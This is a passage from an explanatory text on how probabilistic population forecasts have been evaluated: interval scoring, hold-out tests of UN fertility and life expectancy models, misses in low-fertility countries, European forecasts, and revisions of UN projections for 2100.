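| Alkema and colleagues, 2011 | European countries, average | 0.6 |
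| Lutz and colleagues, 2001 | World regions with a TFR below 2 | 1.0 |
| Uncertain Population of Europe project | European countries, average | 1.7 |

Expert judgement has produced both narrow and wide intervals, so the choice between experts and statistics does not by itself determine the width. The 2001 intervals describe whole regions, whose fertility should vary less than that of single countries, yet they are wider than those of Alkema and colleagues.

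The Uncertain Population of Europe project simulated 3,000 futures to 2050 for each of 18 countries. To set its forecast intervals, its researchers began with time-series models, adjusted the results using the errors of past official forecasts in 14 countries, and adjusted them again after interviewing experts. They argued that Europe's demographic trends had repeatedly surprised forecasters and that nothing suggested the future would be easier to predict.

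Alkema and colleagues reply that their own model would have made smaller errors, but this does not fully answer the argument. A better model may still fail to predict a new kind of change, as the official forecasters did.

The way the project measured past errors may also have widened its intervals. The project counted high and low variants as forecasts, because statistical offices rarely said which variant they considered most likely. If an office published variants of 1.5, 1.8 and 2.1, and the TFR turned out to be 1.7, the medium variant was off by only 0.1, but the average error of the three was 0.23.

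For world population in 2100, the 80 per cent interval was 6.5 billion wide in the 2001 forecast by Lutz and colleagues and 2.7 billion wide in the 2014 forecast by Gerland and colleagues. Much of this difference comes from assumptions about how closely fertility in different regions moves together. Lutz and colleagues assumed a correlation of 0.7 between regions because media and reproductive technology were becoming more global. When they assumed no correlation in fertility and lowered the one for life expectancy from 0.9 to 0.7, the width fell to 4.0 billion, still about 50 per cent wider than the 2014 interval.

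With these changes, the chance of a peak by 2100 stayed at about 86 per cent. The 2014 disagreement about the peak therefore came from the central paths of fertility, not from the width of the intervals.

Gerland and colleagues' 95 per cent interval for world population in 2100 ran from 9.0 to 13.2 billion, according to Dartmouth's *UN makes population growth projections*. IIASA's medium scenario for that year was 9.0 billion, so the statistical model gave only about a 2.5 per cent chance of a population as small as the one IIASA's demographers thought most likely. Like the UN's other intervals, this one left out uncertainty about the choice of model.

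## How the intervals have fared against later data

Demographers cannot yet check projections for 2100, but they can test the same methods over shorter periods. In a hold-out test, they fit a model without data from recent decades and use it to forecast those decades. They can also compare older published forecasts with the values later observed or estimated. The UN's models do fairly well in hold-out tests. Published forecasts have done less well, at least for fertility in countries where it was already low.

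### Scoring an interval forecast

Suppose three forecasters each give a single 80 per cent interval for the TFR of five countries, and all three intervals are centred on 1.5 children per woman. The actual TFRs turn out to be 1.0, 1.2, 1.4, 1.5 and 1.6.

| Forecaster | Interval | Width | Outturns inside | Average interval score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.3–1.7 | 0.4 | 3 of 5 | 1.2 |
| B | 1.1–1.9 | 0.8 | 4 of 5 | 1.0 |
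| C | 0.5–2.5 | 2.0 | 5 of 5 | 2.0 |

Coverage is the share of outturns inside the interval, and only B has the expected 80 per cent. But a forecaster with no skill could get exactly 80 per cent by giving enormous intervals for four countries and one that is sure to miss for the fifth. Bias is the average difference between the central forecast and the outturn. The five outturns average 1.34, so the central forecast of 1.5 is 0.16 too high on average, and both outturns outside A's interval are below it.

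The interval score, also called the Winkler score, combines width and misses in one number, and lower scores are better. Keilman (2020), in *Evaluating Probabilistic Population Forecasts*, gives a formula equivalent to

score = (u − l) + (2/α) × m

Here l and u are the limits of the interval, α is the stated probability that the outcome lies outside it, and m is how far outside it the outcome falls. The multiplier is 10 for an 80 per cent interval, where α is 0.2, and 40 for a 95 per cent interval. When the outcome is 1.2, it falls 0.1 outside A, which scores 0.4 + 10 × 0.1 = 1.4.

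With this multiplier, forecasters can expect their best scores when they state the limits they believe. If B lowers the bottom limit by 0.01, the extra width adds 0.01 to every score, but the penalty falls by 0.10 each time the outcome lies below the interval. The change therefore improves B's average score only if such misses happen more than one time in ten.

An interval score means little by itself, so analysts use it to compare forecasts. The score depends on the units, so Keilman divides population scores by each country's population before comparing countries. When the actual value falls inside the interval, the score does not depend on where.

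### Fertility forecasts from 1980 and 1995

Alkema and colleagues fitted their fertility model to data up to 1980 and forecast the next 30 years, then repeated the test with data up to 1995. The typical error below, in children per woman, is the square root of the mean squared error they report.

| Data up to | Period forecast | Below 80% interval | Above 80% interval | Outside 95% interval | Below central forecast | Typical error |
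|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1980 | 1980–1985 | 11% | 11% | 6% | 51% | 0.33 |
| 1980 | 1985–1990 | 10% | 11% | 8% | 49% | 0.47 |
| 1980 | 1990–1995 | 14% | 8% | 11% | 55% | 0.62 |
| 1980 | 1995–2000 | 21% | 7% | 13% | 62% | 0.77 |
| 1980 | 2000–2005 | 21% | 7% | 9% | 62% | 0.79 |
| 1980 | 2005–2010 | 15% | 7% | 6% | 61% | 0.77 |
| 1995 | 1995–2000 | 19% | 4% | 10% | 67% | 0.26 |
| 1995 | 2000–2005 | 19% | 6% | 7% | 63% | 0.41 |
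| 1995 | 2005–2010 | 11% | 5% | 5% | 61% | 0.46 |

If an 80 per cent interval is well calibrated, about 10 per cent of outcomes should fall above it and about 10 per cent below. The results for the first ten years after 1980 match this almost exactly. From the late 1990s on, the forecasts were more often too high than too low. Alkema and colleagues call the intervals reasonably well calibrated and note the slight overprediction.

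The results for 1995–2000 are similar whether the forecast started just before the period or 15 years earlier. This is probably because fertility in many countries fell unusually fast in those years, and no forecast based on earlier data allowed for it. If the model had only become less reliable with time, the forecast from 1995 should have done much better.

The typical error in the longer test stops growing after about 20 years. By then, many countries had reached low fertility, where countries differ less and the model projects smaller changes. The intervals therefore do not have to keep widening at the same pace to remain calibrated.

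### Opposite biases at high and low fertility

*Anticipating Continued Global Fertility Decline via Neural Forecasting* tests a more recent version of the UN's fertility model. It refits the model to data up to 1995, 2000 and 2006, each time forecasting 15 years ahead for 144 countries and territories. Because it uses the software's default settings and estimates taken directly from surveys, censuses and registers, it tests the method, not the intervals the UN published.

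Overall, the 80 and 95 per cent intervals contained close to 80 and 95 per cent of the observations, but the errors differed with the starting level of fertility.

| TFR at the start | Result for the UN's model |
|---|---|
| Below 1.5 | Forecasts too high by 0.08 on average, and by 0.12 in years 11–15 |
| 1.5 to 2.1 | 19.6% of observations below the 80% intervals; coverage about 63% in years 11–15 |
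| 2.1 or more | Forecasts too low by 0.09 on average; coverage close to 80% at long horizons |

In the middle group, which matters most for the intervals, the model projected that fertility would stabilise or recover too early. It forecast rises from starting TFRs below 1.66 and falls from those above, whereas the observed dividing line was about 1.5. By the last five years of the forecasts, more than a third of observations were outside the 80% intervals, which were meant to exclude a fifth.

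In Hong Kong, Macao, Taiwan and South Korea, the TFR was already below 1.2 in 2006. The UN's model projected a rise in all four, but fertility fell, in South Korea to below one child per woman. The neural network and a simpler regression made the same error. The UN's model did better than both in Romania, Germany and Slovenia, where fertility recovered more strongly. In Kazakhstan, where fertility was already rising in 2006, all three wrongly projected a decline.

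The test's end dates may make the model's assumption that low fertility recovers look more accurate than it is. In 60 cases, fertility started below 1.5 and was higher 15 years later, but in 51 of them it has since fallen below its level at the end of the test. Some recoveries peaked in 2015 or 2021, when the forecasts from 2000 and 2006 ended. A test that ended a few years later would probably have found a larger bias.

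The UN's model still does well compared with other methods. Its median percentage error was 9.0, against 8.4 for the neural network and 12.6 for a simple extrapolation of each country's trend. The neural network's interval scores were only 6 to 7 per cent better than the UN model's, and its developers chose the comparison. There is not yet an obvious alternative that gives much narrower intervals with the same coverage.

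### Tests of life expectancy and population

In *Bayesian Probabilistic Projections of Life Expectancy*, Raftery, Chunn and colleagues fitted their model to data for men in 158 countries up to 1995. They then forecast life expectancy for the next two five-year periods, which gave 316 predictions to check.

| Stated probability | Outturns inside | Average distance from centre to limit (years) |
|---|---|---|
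| 80% | 82.0% | 1.66 |
| 90% | 89.2% | 2.13 |
| 95% | 92.1% | 2.54 |

The 95 per cent intervals missed about 8 per cent of observed values instead of the expected 5, which suggests that large errors were somewhat more common than a normal distribution implies. The central forecasts of life expectancy were off by 1.07 years on average, compared with 1.86 years when a UN analyst reran the older method of fixed patterns with data up to 1995. The older method predicted that life expectancy in Japan would level off immediately, but it kept rising.

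Latvia was harder to forecast because men's life expectancy there had fallen by 3.8 years between the late 1980s and the early 1990s. The model's 80 per cent interval for 1995–2000 ran from 61.1 to 64.4 years and contained the actual figure. It allowed for both recovery and further decline, which a fixed pattern of gains could not.

These results cover only ten years and leave out the 38 countries with large HIV epidemics, where life expectancy was hardest to forecast in that decade. Raftery, Lalic and Gerland tested the version that projects women's life expectancy and then the gap between the sexes. It outperformed several alternatives over 1995–2010. Rabbi and Mazzuco found less reassuring results in nine Central and Eastern European countries, where no method did best throughout.

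Raftery and colleagues describe a test that used data from 1950 to 1990 to forecast the total populations of 159 countries for 1990–2010. They report that the projections were reasonably accurate and the intervals reasonably well calibrated. Keilman adds that close to 80 per cent of the actual values fell inside the 80 per cent intervals, and close to 95 per cent inside the 95 per cent intervals. This test again left out the 38 countries with large HIV epidemics. A UN demographer in 1990 had to project those countries too, and would not have known which ones to leave out.

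### Hindsight in the design of the model

In a hold-out test, the model is fitted without the later data, but the people who designed it had already seen that data. A model built in 1980 would probably have looked different and produced worse forecasts.

The clearest example is Phase III, the recovery from low fertility, which Alkema and colleagues added because 20 countries had shown one by 2010. Most of that evidence dates from after 1995, so a forecaster in 1980 would have had little reason to include such a phase. The designers also kept the simplest version of the Phase III model partly because it was well calibrated in these same tests, which makes its good results in them weaker evidence of its accuracy.

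The life expectancy test has a similar problem. It used data only up to 1995, but the cap on long-run gains came from a study published in 2002 that covered the years to 2000. This probably made little difference to a ten-year forecast, since few countries were near the cap.

The first fertility test also used better data than a forecaster would have had in 1980. Its values for 1950–1980 came from the UN's 2008 revision, which drew on surveys and censuses held long after 1980. When Liu and Raftery took the past values and the later outcomes from different revisions, the original model's 80 per cent intervals contained only 74 per cent of outcomes.

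The choice of countries can also improve the test results. Alkema and colleagues left out countries whose fertility had not begun to fall by the start of each test, because no country is in that position today. This is reasonable for judging current projections, but it means the test doesn't measure how well the model predicts the start of a decline.

### Low-fertility countries since 2010

Testing real forecasts avoids all of these problems. Keilman wrote in 2020 that, to his knowledge, nobody had tried a genuine evaluation of a probabilistic population forecast before. The UN issued its first official probabilistic forecasts for all countries only in 2014, so there is little later data to test even its oldest intervals against.

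The parameters that Alkema and colleagues published allow a rough check of the intervals. Their 2011 model supplied the medium fertility paths of the 2010 revision. For a country already in Phase III, the model's intervals depend only on the latest TFR and three parameters: a long-run mean of 2.1, an autoregressive parameter of 0.906 and a standard deviation of 0.09. Of the six countries they report in detail, Italy and the United States were in Phase III. The Singapore row uses the long-run level of 1.5 from the 2014 version, with the average autoregressive parameter (0.89) and standard deviation (0.10) that Raftery and colleagues estimated for all Phase III countries.

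| Country | Starting TFR | Period | Calculated 80% interval | Calculated 95% interval | Recent TFR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Italy | 1.38 in 2005–2010 | 2020–2025 | 1.38–1.75 | 1.29–1.84 | 1.18 in 2024 |
| United States | 2.09 in 2005–2010 | 2020–2025 | 1.91–2.27 | 1.81–2.37 | About 1.6 |
| Singapore | 1.24 around 2015 | Around 2025 | 1.12–1.47 | 1.03–1.56 | 0.87 in 2025 |

In all three countries, fertility is below the 95 per cent interval. The comparison is somewhat unfair because the intervals describe five-year averages, while the recent figures for Italy and Singapore are for single years. The Singapore interval also leaves out uncertainty about the long-run level. But the misses are too large for these details to explain. The US figure is more than three standard deviations below the central forecast.

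The assumption that fertility would return to 2.1 explains only part of this. Alexander and Raftery report that when the team estimated the world's long-run mean from the data, it got 1.85. Using 1.85 instead of 2.1 would put the lower 95 per cent limit at 1.22 for Italy and 1.75 for the United States, still above recent fertility. So the random departures were also too small. The team had estimated their size from a short period in which low fertility was mostly rising.

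The half-child range would have done better in these cases. Used as an 80 per cent interval, half a child on either side of the central forecast would have contained all three recent figures, with an interval score of 1.0 each time. The calculated intervals score 2.4 for Italy, about 3.5 for the United States and 2.9 for Singapore. But when the model's narrower interval contains the later figure, it scores about 0.4, so the half-child range would be better overall only if misses of this size occurred in more than about a quarter of countries.

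China's fertility has also fallen much further than expected. A recent estimate of 1.01 children per woman is already below 1.08, the lower bound of the 80 per cent interval that Alkema and colleagues gave for 2045–2050. Part of the error came from the starting value, which was disputed.

The UN's 2014 projections of Nigeria's fertility proved too high, largely because the estimates they started from were too high. Even the later estimates are uncertain by a few tenths of a child per woman, so a gap of that size between projection and estimate could come from an error in either one.

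Early evidence on the current projections is consistent with the results for low-fertility countries. Aris reports 9.3 per cent fewer births than projected across 37 countries. If lower fertility rates account for the whole shortfall, it is equivalent to 0.14 of a child per woman at a projected TFR of 1.5. This is a large error so soon after a revision, but the 37 countries may not be typical.

### Life expectancy in the pandemic

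The pandemic severely tested forecasts of life expectancy. According to the United Nations, global life expectancy fell to 70.9 years in 2021, the worst year, and reached 73.3 years in 2024. If it had risen steadily by 0.2 years per year to reach the 2024 figure, it would have been 72.7 years in 2021, about 1.8 years higher than it was.

Five-year averages reduce the effect of such a shock. If the shortfall was 1.8 years in 2021, half that in 2020 and 2022, and zero in the other two years of the period, the average loss over the five years is 0.7 years. In the test by Raftery, Chunn and colleagues, the 80 per cent intervals for the first five-year period extended 1.3 years either way on average. A country with an average loss could therefore have stayed inside its interval, while one that lost twice as much could have fallen outside.

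If countries' errors are independent, world average life expectancy varies about as much as the average of 15 equally large countries, because China and India have so many people. Its 80 per cent interval would extend only 0.34 years either way, and a shortfall of 0.7 years would have about a 1 in 250 chance. The same pandemic can therefore be an ordinary bad outcome for many individual countries but a very unlikely one for the world.

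### Forecasts for Norway, the Netherlands and France

Keilman evaluated several real probabilistic forecasts of total population up to 2019. They included a forecast for Norway starting from 1996, which he had made with two colleagues, and forecasts starting from 2003 by the Uncertain Population of Europe project.

Both forecasts for Norway were too low from about 2005. After the European Union expanded, far more workers came from Poland, the Baltic states and other countries in the region than the forecasters had expected. Norway's actual population was more than one standard deviation above the European project's central forecast in every year from 2004 to 2019. The project had given fertility very wide intervals, but unexpectedly high migration still caused a persistent error in total population.

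In the Netherlands, the population was outside both the official 67 per cent intervals and the European project's 80 per cent intervals for a few years, then returned to them after 2011. Both forecasts would therefore have been judged failures in 2010 but successes in 2015.

The French forecast went wrong from the start. It used a population of 59.6 million for 2003, which the French statistical office later revised to 60.1 million. Keilman measured the effect with the Dawid–Sebastiani score:

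score = ln σ² + (μ − y)²/σ²

Here μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the forecast, and y is the observed value. The score for 2005 was 49.6, which implies that the population was about seven standard deviations from the central forecast. When Keilman raised the forecast by the correction, the score fell to 5.2, equivalent to about three standard deviations.

The starting error mattered less as time passed, because the intervals widened far beyond half a million people. By 2019 the original forecast had a score of 2.0, compared with about 1.7 after the correction.

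### The record for world population

The world's population has been much easier to forecast than the populations of single countries. Our World in Data compares old UN projections with the UN's latest estimates. The 1968 revision projected 4.46 billion people for 1980, less than half a per cent above the current estimate of 4.44 billion. Its projection for 2000 was considerably too high. Most later revisions were close to the final estimates for the world, though not for every region.

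Only about a fifth of countries had a 2005 population between the low and high variants projected in 1995. A difference of half a child per woman changes a population little in ten years. In a country with a TFR of 3 and 25 births per thousand inhabitants each year, the change is about 4 per cent. A census correction or a wave of migration can easily change the figure by more.

IIASA's probabilistic forecasts of world population have also done well. Its 1996 projections gave a median of 7.9 billion for 2020, with a 95 per cent interval of 7.5 to 8.3 billion, and the UN now estimates about 7.9 billion. In 2001, Lutz, Sanderson and Scherbov projected 7.8 billion for 2025, with an 80 per cent interval of 7.2 to 8.5 billion. The UN's figure is about 8.2 billion, inside the interval but well above the median. This is consistent with fertility in Africa having declined more slowly than the team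 expected.

Each of these forecasts can be compared with only one outcome for the world, which isn't enough to show whether its stated probabilities were right. An interval three times as wide would also have contained the figure. The 2001 forecast's more distinctive prediction, that world population would peak around 2070, remains untested.

The UN's own projections for 2100 have changed considerably between revisions.

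| Revision | World population in 2100 (billions) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 10.1 | – |
| 2012 | 10.9 | 9.0–13.2 |
| 2015 | 11.2 | 9.5–13.3 |
| 2017 | 11.2 | 9.6–13.2 |
| 2019 | 10.9 | 9.4–12.7 |
| 2022 | 10.4 | 8.9–12.4 |
| 2024 | 10.2 | 9.0–11.4 |

The 2024 figure is 6 per cent below the one expected a decade earlier. The United Nations cites lower fertility in China and other large countries, and slightly faster declines in some high-fertility regions, as reasons. Most of the reduction since 2015 reverses the increase between the 2010 and 2015 revisions.

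The central figure fell by 0.7 billion between the 2012 and 2024 projections, which is consistent with the stated uncertainty. If the distributions are normal, the 2012 interval implies a standard deviation of 1.07 billion and the 2024 interval one of 0.61 billion. New information between the two projections should then typically have moved the central figure by √(1.07² − 0.61²) = 0.88 billion.

The direction of the changes is slightly more worrying. Each of the four revisions after 2015 lowered the figure, though only slightly in 2017. If a rise and a fall are equally likely each time, the chance of four falls in a row is 1 in 16. That is weak evidence that the projections were too high, and China's fertility contributed to several of the falls. The interval also narrowed by about a third between 2022 and 2024. Two more years of data add little information about 2100, so most of this narrowing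 probably comes from changes in the method.

### Revised estimates of the past

Evaluators have to compare projections with estimates of what happened, and for many countries those estimates change from one revision to the next. The UN Population Division updates them along with its projections as new data and better methods become available. When the National Research Council assessed UN and World Bank projections going back to the 1950s, it had to use the UN's own 1999 estimates for comparison. It warned that these estimates might change, although it did not expect this to alter the main findings.

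Suppose the UN estimates that a country has a TFR of 6.0 and forecasts 5.5 five years later, with an interval of 5.2 to 5.8. A new survey then shows that fertility was really 5.5 at the start and has since fallen to 5.0. The forecast correctly predicted a fall of 0.5, but the new figure of 5.0 is below the interval. The forecast therefore fails if evaluators score the level of fertility and succeeds if they score the change. Scoring the level is more relevant to people who plan schools, because they need the level to be right, but scoring the change is a better way to judge the curve.

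If the intervals are read as forecasts of future UN estimates, they should be compared with the UN's later estimates, even if those are wrong. But where recent data are scarce, UN analysts may fill the gap by continuing the earlier trend. The forecast also continues that trend, which partly explains why it matches the later estimate. National birth registers avoid this problem, but they are most complete in rich countries with low fertility, so an evaluation based on them covers mainly the countries where the model's recent forecasts have been least accurate.

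### Misses in many countries at once

If forecast errors were independent across 200 countries, an average of 10 per cent of outcomes would fall below a well-calibrated 80 per cent interval, with a standard deviation of about 2 percentage points. The 21 per cent that Alkema and colleagues found for 1995–2000 would then be overwhelming evidence that the model was faulty.

However, countries' errors are correlated. Keilman objects to the test of population forecasts on these grounds, noting that the population sizes of 56 African countries are not 56 separate pieces of evidence. If the errors of every pair of countries had a correlation of 0.1, 200 countries would provide about as much information as 24 independent ones, and the standard deviation of the share would rise from 2 to about 6 percentage points. A result of 21 per cent would then be less than two standard deviations above the expected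 10, which is unusual but not extraordinary.

By the same calculation, coverage close to 80 per cent in one test is weaker support for a model than the number of countries suggests. A model whose intervals would on average miss 15 per cent of outcomes on one side could easily miss only 10 per cent in one period because fertility happened to fall more slowly everywhere.

Successive periods are not independent either. Norway's population was above the European project's central forecast for 16 years in a row, mainly because of one unexpected wave of immigration. In the tests from 1995, 2000 and 2006, the forecast periods also overlap, so a rapid fall in fertility around 2010 counts against more than one forecast. The neural network study therefore gives more weight to whether a difference has the same direction from all three starting dates than to its statistical significance. At very low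 fertility, the UN model had larger errors than the neural network from every starting date, so that difference is consistent by this standard.
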